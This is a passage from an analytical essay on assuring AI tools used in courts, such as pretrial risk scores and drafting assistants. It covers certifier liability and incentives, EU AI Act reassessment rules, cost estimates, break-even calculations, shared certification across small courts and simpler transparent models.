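In 2023 Birss became the first British judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT. Legal Cheek reports that he told an audience he took "full personal responsibility", and that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. A judge who can check the output this way does not need a certificate for the system. The judge in Hale's case cannot recognise a wrong risk score by looking at it, so a certificate could justify her reliance on the score, much as a regulator's approval justifies a doctor's reliance on a drug.

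The same certificate could also leave nobody responsible. Suppose the county buys a certified risk score, the judge detains Hale partly because of it, and a study later finds that the score overstates the risk for young men. The judge could truthfully say that she relied on the certificate, the county could truthfully say that it bought a certified product, and the supplier could truthfully say that it met every criterion. The certifier could truthfully say that it examined the data and never claimed that the score was accurate in this county.

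Quiniou suggested that certification could partly exonerate a "legal entity acting in good faith" when a certified system causes a problem. He was writing about organisations and did not mention judges. Protection from liability gives a company a reason to submit to an examination it might otherwise refuse. It also weakens the company's reason to keep looking for faults once it has the certificate, though less so if the exoneration is only partial.

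American law on medical devices offers a useful comparison. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that regulators had cleared because it resembled an existing device, a review that took about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours on average. Both decisions depended on the wording of a federal statute, but the protection that a certificate gives a court's AI system should likewise depend on how thoroughly somebody examined the system.

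The protection a certificate gives should also depend on what the certifiers examined. A certificate for the score's data could excuse the judge for not discovering that the developer had matched records badly, but not for ignoring Hale's out-of-date pending charge, using a pretrial score at sentencing, or relying on an expired certificate. The county could cite the certificate to explain why it chose the product, but not why it never validated the score locally. The supplier has the weakest claim to protection, since it knows most about the system and chose what to show the certifier. It should have no protection if it concealed a fault.

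None of this should limit Hale's ability to challenge his detention, because whether the judge deserves blame is a separate question from whether Hale should be in jail. If a study shows that Hale's score was wrong, an appeal court should be able to reconsider his detention even if everyone involved acted reasonably. A certificate that prevented this would protect the institutions and harm the defendant.

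### Who answers for a bad certificate

A certifier can make mistakes too. Quiniou recognised that CEPEJ would bear "institutional and moral responsibility" if it certified a defective platform, and that a malfunction in its monitoring program would undermine decisions judges had made with the software. One of his solutions was to have an approved body certify the technical parts, which would limit CEPEJ's direct responsibility. This might divide the work efficiently, but it would also let CEPEJ blame the other body.

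A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, deceived its certifier for years. It filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or examine the company's business records. The certifier had to take such steps only when it had evidence that the products might not meet the requirements. A certifier of court software with equally narrow duties could approve a supplier's procedures without testing whether the software's scores were right.

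Deception is easier when the certifier wants to please its client. If suppliers choose and pay the certifier, it has a reason to please them, because a strict certifier would lose customers to a lenient one. The best evidence comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year randomised experiment on these audits. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit.

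For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers tested these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the source of payment mattered, but it does suggest that a certification scheme should adopt all of the changes.

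Repeating a measurement is harder for court software than for a chimney, but a second examiner could draw a fresh sample of court files, or run the same tool on a different set of sealed cases, and compare the results with the first certificate.

### Updates and new assessments

Whenever a system changes, someone must decide whether the old certificate still applies. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same court continues to use it. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is reasonable for minor adjustments, but a supplier could describe future changes so broadly that it rarely needs a new assessment. Since the supplier also carries out the assessment, it has little reason to decide that a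 new one is necessary.

Quiniou proposed that the company or administration offering a certified system should appoint an "AI officer" to monitor the system continuously, much like the data protection officers that many European organisations already have. An officer inside the company would know about an update sooner than anyone outside. But it is difficult for employees to tell their employer that its best-selling product needs recertifying, so the officer should be required to report directly to the certifier.

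English courts review new AI products and new uses of them, but an unannounced change to the model behind an approved product may not count as either and so may escape review. The simplest safeguard is for the supplier to announce each change in advance and keep the certified version running until someone has tested the new one.

### Public certifiers, published reports and audit rights

A public certifier would stop suppliers from shopping for a lenient examiner. It could charge every applicant the same fee and pay staff from a common budget, though it would still need to avoid depending on a high number of applications. In criminal cases, the state that employs the certifier also prosecutes the defendants, so defence lawyers would have reason to doubt a certificate from a justice ministry. A body under an independent board that included defence lawyers would be more credible, and so would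 one serving several countries, as CEPEJ might have done.

Published reports are cheaper and help under any of the arrangements. If a company assesses its own system but has to publish its sample sizes, error rates and refusals to disclose, a university or defence lawyer can look for mistakes. The Law Society of England and Wales has asked the government to publish the results of its trials of AI assistants in criminal courts, Nation.Cymru reports. Suppliers may object that a full report would reveal trade secrets. In Quiniou's study, the solution was to let the certifier see the source code in confidence, and a certifier could publish its findings without the code.

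A report might also make a case less fair if only one side could afford an expert to interpret it. Courts could reduce that side's advantage by requiring a short summary of what the examiner tested, how often the system failed and for whom. Hale's lawyer has only a few minutes before the hearing, and is more likely to read a one-page summary than a hundred-page report.

Audit rights let a court investigate problems that appear after the system is certified. They belong in the contract because a court has the most bargaining power before it signs. A useful clause would let the court choose an examiner, obtain logs and documentation, test the system in bulk, and suspend payment if the supplier refuses to cooperate. It would also let the court share the results with defendants and other courts, since a supplier could otherwise allow an audit but use a confidentiality agreement to keep the findings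 secret.

A supplier can't grant a court rights that it doesn't have itself, so Learned Hand could not promise access to OpenAI's or Google's training data. The contract for such a product should secure output testing and notice when an underlying model changes, since the supplier can provide both.

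## Costs of training and certification against their benefits

Training judges, validating an AI system locally and having an outside body certify it take money that a court could spend on something else, such as longer bail hearings. Together they make up assurance, the grounds a court has for relying on a system. Whether assurance is worth its cost depends mainly on how many cases it covers and how many wrong rulings it prevents. Courts can easily count the cases, but there is very little evidence on how many wrong rulings assurance prevents.

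### What each part costs and who pays

| Cost | Who usually bears it | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' hours in training | The court, and people whose cases wait | When judges join or the tool changes |
| Course design | The court system, a university or a foundation | When the tool or the law changes |
| Certification fee | The supplier, which can raise its price | When the certificate expires or the system changes |
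| Local validation | The county or state, sometimes a foundation | Every few years |
| Record-keeping | The supplier builds the logs and the court stores them | Continuously |
| Delay | People whom a good tool would have helped | At every new assessment |

Some of the most detailed public estimates come from the EU. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of certifying an AI system developed for €170,000. The certifier would charge €18,200 and the supplier would spend 150 hours on paperwork at €32 an hour, for a total of €23,000. The total would fall to €16,800 if the product already needed an inspection and the certifier could examine the AI at the same time.

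The certifier's fee covers about 50 hours of work at €300 to €400 an hour. Fourteen of those hours are for the training data, including ten for auditing it. If an examiner spent the ten hours comparing 300 records with the original court files, they would have two minutes per file. At 15 minutes per file, the comparison would take 75 hours and cost €22,500 at the study's audit rate, almost as much as the study's estimate for the whole certificate.

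The European Commission's impact assessment of April 2021 estimated that an outside review would cost only €3,000 to €7,500, because it counted one to two and a half days of reading the supplier's documents and no testing. It estimated that complying with the rules on data, documentation and information would cost a supplier another €6,000 to €7,000 per system, excluding work companies would do anyway.

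These figures are forecasts from 2021. Renda and colleagues left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and most of the experts they consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. As the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out, the study covers only the cost of compliance, so it cannot show whether the rules are worth having.

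A larger cost may be the quality management system, the documented procedures a company follows to design, test and correct its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. They based this on an expert's figures for a medical-device company with 100 employees. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have such procedures even if they assess their own compliance. A start-up that sells one drafting tool to courts cannot spread the cost over many products, as an established publisher can.

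The court also has running costs. The Commission expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, about a tenth of one full-time job. That is roughly 170 hours, or less than three and a half minutes for each of 3,000 cases. It expected record-keeping to cost users almost nothing because the software keeps its own logs. But a court will have more work if it preserves those logs for appeals and decides which parts the parties may see.

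Prices for local validation, judges' courses and court AI contracts are harder to find, but validation is a recurring expense. California requires it at least every three years. Yolo County (2021) validated its tool, and three years later its probation department paid for RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024). The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020) describes a bill that would have required an independent study every five years, which a state grant fund could have paid for. The MacArthur Foundation, a charity, funded Policy Research's validation study of 4,570 cases from a South Dakota county.

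Training also takes time and resources from people outside the court. According to an analysis for the New Mexico Legislature, the state's public defenders held training on the PSA in June 2017. They needed a conference room for 350 people, several expert trainers and up to two and a half hours of each participant's time, or up to 875 working hours if the room was full. The defenders warned that this effort would be wasted if the courts changed to another tool. That loss would not appear in a court's own budget.

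### The break-even test

Assurance is worth adding to a tool if

**cases × reduction in wrong rulings × harm per wrong ruling > fixed costs + (judges × hours × hourly cost)**

Fixed costs, such as designing the course and certifying and validating the system, do not depend on the number of judges. Costs and benefits must cover the same period. The reduction in wrong rulings is the fall in the share of cases that end in one, minus any new mistakes that assurance causes.

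Two hypothetical courts pay $150,000 in fixed costs and train each judge for eight hours at $150 an hour.

| | Small court | Large court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 20 | 400 |
| Cases | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Fixed costs | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Judges' time | $24,000 | $480,000 |
| **Total** | **$174,000** | **$630,000** |
| **Cost per case** | **$58** | **$10.50** |

If a wrong ruling does $10,000 of harm, the small court breaks even when assurance reduces wrong rulings by 0.58 percentage points, or about 17 cases in 3,000. The large court needs a reduction of 0.105 percentage points, or 63 cases in 60,000. Judges' time costs $8 a case in both courts, so the whole difference comes from the fixed costs, which are $50 a case in the small court and $2.50 in the large one.

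A longer course would remove much of the large court's relative cost advantage. If judges took a 50-hour course, like the one in Colombia, the cost per case would rise from $10.50 to $52.50 at the large court and from $58 to $100 at the small one.

The cost per case depends just as much on how long the training and certificate remain valid. Suppose the small court hears 3,000 cases a year. If both remain valid for three years, the cost falls to about $19 a case. If the supplier replaces its language model every six months and the court has to repeat all the fixed spending each time, the cost rises to $108 a case.

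The reduction is also limited because assurance can correct only rulings that the tool affected. If the tool changed one ruling in 18, as the PSA did in Dane County, it would change roughly 167 of the small court's 3,000 rulings, and assurance would have to correct about one in ten of those to break even. Training could exceed this limit if it also led judges to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

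### Whether the tool is worth having at all

Buying the tool can be a mistake even if the court passes this test. Suppose the small court makes 300 wrong rulings a year without a tool. It is considering two risk scores, each licensed for $60,000 a year. Tool A reduces wrong rulings slightly, and tool B increases them. Assurance costs $174,000 and prevents 20 wrong rulings with either tool. The totals add the court's spending to $10,000 of harm for each wrong ruling.

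| | Tool A: wrong rulings | Tool A: total cost | Tool B: wrong rulings | Tool B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 300 | $3,000,000 | 300 | $3,000,000 |
| Tool without assurance | 290 | $2,960,000 | 310 | $3,160,000 |
| Tool with assurance | 270 | $2,934,000 | 290 | $3,134,000 |

With either tool, assurance costs $174,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm, so it is worth adding. But the court should buy only tool A. Even with assurance, tool B costs more than having no tool, although it leads to fewer wrong rulings. A supplier could truthfully advertise that certification improved tool B, and a court that compared only the last two rows would miss the cheapest option.

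The court will not know in advance which kind of tool it has, so finding out early is valuable. If a validation study led the court to drop tool B, the court would save $160,000 a year compared with using the tool unassured, and it would not need to train any judges.

Waiting for the certification result can also cost the court money. Renda and colleagues cite French and Dutch security certificates for IT products that take two to three months. Going three months without an unassured tool would cost the court $10,000 if the tool is A and save it $40,000 if the tool is B. If the court thinks the two are equally likely, it should wait.

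### Time saved, detention avoided and errors prevented

The best-known claim for language-model tools is that they save time. If an AI chronology saves a clerk 45 minutes, the middle of Judge Rodriguez's estimate, a court that needs 1,000 a year would save 750 hours. Spending 15 minutes checking each one against the file would reduce the saving to 500 hours. At $50 an hour, that is worth $25,000, which might pay for the software but not for $174,000 of assurance.

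His figure is one judge's impression, not a measurement. Wu reports that a Florida chief judge is pleased with his court's early results but is still testing whether the tools save time, and that Los Angeles planned a year-long trial of Learned Hand. Gültekin-Várkonyi warns that courts may rely too heavily on legal AI because they assume it saves time and money. A court could cheaply test whether a tool saves time by timing a few hundred files with and without it, including the time spent correcting mistakes.

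Risk scores save little time at a hearing that lasts a few minutes, so their main financial benefit would be fewer people in jail. A 2026 estimate for the Kentucky Legislature uses an average jail cost of $47.43 per person per day. The state's corrections department predicted that a bill requiring a validated risk score would reduce the number of people in jail before trial, but the number of defendants it would affect was unknown. In Virginia, however, overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall after the state adopted risk scores.

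At Kentucky's rate, keeping Mr Hale in jail needlessly for 30 days would cost about $1,420. If the small court counted only jail costs, assurance would have to reduce the rate of wrong rulings by 4.1 percentage points to break even, which is very unlikely. The $1,420 figure also overstates the saving, because one empty bed does not reduce the number of guards. The county pays for the jail, so a court that paid for assurance itself might receive none of the saving.

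The most important benefit, preventing errors, has the weakest evidence. The field studies measured the effect of giving judges a tool, but not the added effect of training or certification. A court could roughly estimate that effect by testing judges on practice files with planted errors. Suppose the tool gives bad advice in 5% of cases, and training raises the share of bad advice that judges catch from 50% to 60%. Training would then prevent wrong rulings in 0.5% of all cases, which is slightly too few to justify the cost for the small court but more than enough for the large one.

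But if the same training made judges reject 1% more of the good advice, it would cause new mistakes in 0.95% of cases and do more harm than good, because good advice is much more common than bad. Some of the training trials outside the courts found this kind of added suspicion of good advice.

### Harms without a market price

The $10,000 for a wrong ruling is an invented number, and no invoice could supply a real one. If Hale is wrongly jailed for a few weeks, he can lose his job or his flat, and an economist can estimate those losses in money. He also loses his freedom and time with his family. If the judge wrongly releases him, the harm falls on whoever he robs or injures. The two errors should have separate values, because training that made judges release fewer people could reduce wrongful releases but increase wrongful detentions.

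Officials can calculate the cost of preventing each wrong detention instead of first putting a price on liberty. If the small court expects its $174,000 to prevent ten wrong detentions, each will cost $17,400 to prevent. Officials can then say publicly whether that is too much to spend to keep one person from being jailed by mistake. This is still a judgment about the value of liberty, but voters and defence lawyers can see it and object.

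A tool that is slightly too harsh towards everyone could cause the same total harm as one that is very harsh towards young men. A court may reasonably spend more to correct the second, because it repeatedly harms the same group. Some duties should not depend on a comparison of costs and benefits. Colombian judges, for example, must disclose their use of AI to the parties even if disclosure costs more than it saves, and a court's budget affects only how it complies.

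Public trust is even harder to measure, because it doesn't fall by a fixed amount with each mistake. Thousands of small errors may go unnoticed, while one order with invented plaintiffs makes national news. Eric Posner, a law professor, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with technology that is known to hallucinate. Assurance can protect trust by preventing such a scandal, but it can also make one worse if people learn that the court cited a certificate that never covered the fault.

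### Independent checks for every high-risk system

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* calls for independent audits of all high-risk systems. It argues that letting suppliers assess themselves against standards risks giving private companies too much regulatory power. The economic case for certification is good when many courts use the same product. If a supplier passed a €23,000 certification bill on to 50 courts, each would pay €460. That price would be a poor reason to refuse certification, although a certificate this cheap would leave out local validation and probably most of the work on court files.

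A better objection is that there are too few certifiers. Renda and colleagues found that qualified certifiers were extremely scarce, and expected prices to be much higher in the early years of regulation. If every court tool needed a certificate at once, some certifiers would be inexperienced and the rest would have long queues.

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues more broadly in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the rules to December 2027 has not solved the underlying problems. The technical standards are unfinished, and standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education alike may be close to useless in some of those fields. Certifiers who can work under several EU laws are scarce. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because no standard existed may still have no standard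 to follow at the new deadline.

Raposo does not think this burden strengthens people's rights. She argues that rules too complicated to apply consistently protect nobody well and favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time". Her argument applies well to court software. A large legal publisher can afford a new quality system, but a small company with a better drafting tool may decide not to sell to courts. Judges would then have fewer products to choose from, probably at higher prices.

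*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists high compliance costs, repetitive documentation and overstretched certifiers among the complaints about the EU AI Act. The European Commission conceded, when proposing changes to the Act, that late standards and late appointments of certifiers could raise costs for public authorities as well as businesses. Eunews (2025) reports an estimate that simpler documentation for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year across the whole economy.

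CEPS, the research institute that led the 2021 cost study, had already answered an earlier version of the complaint. Its paper *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) rejected a widely reported claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. That figure came from applying the study's highest estimate, 17% of development costs, to all AI spending. The study had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that many companies already did part of the work the Act requires. The reply is sound for the economy as a whole, but less reassuring for a company whose only product is a high-risk court tool.

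A second reply concerns the harm weak rules can do. Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that critics fear companies will rush risky systems onto the market before the deadline, because many systems already in use will escape the rules unless they are substantially changed. For courts, the exemption is only temporary, but an existing risk score could still go unexamined until August 2030. If that score overstates the risk for young men, the delay will harm them.

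Raposo is right that a postponement fixes nothing by itself. But the shortage of certifiers she describes matters little for courts at present, because suppliers of court software assess their own products. Those suppliers mainly lack a finished standard written with courts in mind. Providing one would reduce their costs without weakening anyone's protection.

### Assurance in proportion to the risk

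*Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching each requirement to the severity and uncertainty of the possible harm. The break-even test similarly supports matching spending to the task, because the harm from a wrong ruling and the number of preventable errors vary between tasks. If a mistake in a scheduling tool causes $200 of harm, the small court would have to prevent 870 mistakes in 3,000 cases to justify spending $174,000 on assurance. The court should spend far less on such a tool and keep the money for the risk score.

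Uncertainty about a tool is a separate reason to spend money on testing it. A court that has ten years of local results for a risk score may learn little from another study. But even a small test could change a court's view of a drafting tool it has just bought, if the tool has no published error rates.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to judge the risk before the evidence exists. A court could protect itself by first running a cheap test of every tool on a few dozen files, then paying for a full examination if the test finds serious errors or the court wants to use the tool for more important work.

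### Shared certification for small courts

Twenty courts the size of the small one have 400 judges and 60,000 cases in total. If they use the same tool and share the cost of one course, one certificate and one validation study, their cost per case falls from $58 to $10.50, the same as the large court's. If each court also spends $20,000 checking its own records, the cost rises to about $17 a case, still less than a third of what it would pay alone.

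Courts often use the same tools. The Judicial Council of California (2024) lists 17 courts in a state pilot that relied on versions of just three risk scores. Los Angeles County, with about ten million people, and Sierra County, with about 3,000, both used one of these, the PSA. An examination of the PSA's original data would be equally useful to both counties, but Sierra County could never afford one by itself.

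A state can also pay for the tool itself. In 2017 the Texas Legislative Budget Board estimated that a statewide bail risk score would cost $950,000 to build and $190,000 a year to run, at no cost to counties. Over the first five years that comes to $1.71 million, or about $6,700 for each of the state's 254 counties. The estimate does not include an independent check.

Sharing works less well for local validation. New Mexico extended the PSA to six more judicial districts by June 2023, and the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* covers several districts in one study. Pooling gives small districts enough cases, but the result can be wrong for a district with unusual policing. California's annual reports also pool small courts by size, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page, but two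 small counties may have little else in common.

Courts that share a tool can also end up using different versions of it. Nevada built its risk score in 2016 and validated it on data from three counties. By September 2025, when Nevada Courts (2025) published a plan to revalidate the score, judges were using two slightly different versions. The new study has to test both, or some courts may be relying on results for a version they don't use.

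### Simpler tools that anyone can check

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that courts should use a transparent model rather than try to explain an opaque one when the transparent model would predict equally well. An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about how the model works. She thought that for data such as age and criminal record, courts usually did not have to give up accuracy for simplicity.

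Her main example was a one-sentence rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Hale is 21 and has one conviction, so the rule predicts no arrest unless his pending charge counts as an earlier offence. His lawyer could see at once that the prediction depends on that charge, and could also object that the rule treats men and women differently.

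Other evidence supports Rudin on accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest that complex models have little data to use, because a risk score is based on a handful of facts rather than images or long texts. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

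Neither approach is very accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who later got into trouble than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that six pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73%.

A simple public formula also saves money, because nobody has to negotiate access to it and a university or defence office can test it without a contract. If this halved the small court's fixed costs, assurance would fall from $58 to $33 a case. The court would still need local validation, because a simple rule can be as badly calibrated as a complicated one. It would also need another way to read long files.

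### No tool

The $58 that the small court spends on assurance for each case would pay for 23 minutes of a judge's time, or 31 minutes if the licence fee is added. Without the software, a small court could give Hale several times as much time as an ordinary Illinois hearing takes. His lawyer might use that time to show that the pending charge no longer exists. The real gain would be smaller, because prosecutors, defenders and courtroom staff must also be paid.

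The choice looks different in the large court, where $10.50 buys about four minutes. The case for using no tool is therefore strongest when a court has few cases, no partners to share the cost, and no good evidence that the tool improves rulings.

Longer hearings might not improve decisions, since the Harris County magistrates often disagreed about similar cases and most of the mid-Atlantic judges made worse decisions than their tool. A court that rejects software should test its unaided judges the same way, by measuring how often they disagree and what happens to the people they release.

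A court may also find that a "no tool" policy is hard to enforce. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, warns that judges and clerks already use general-purpose chatbots without guidance, and that very rigid restrictions may limit official adoption without giving courts the skills to oversee AI. Thomson Reuters, which published the article, sells AI tools to courts, but the problem is real, as the clerk in Judge Wingate's chambers who used Perplexity did not need a court contract. A court that buys no AI tools should still pay for a short course on chatbots.
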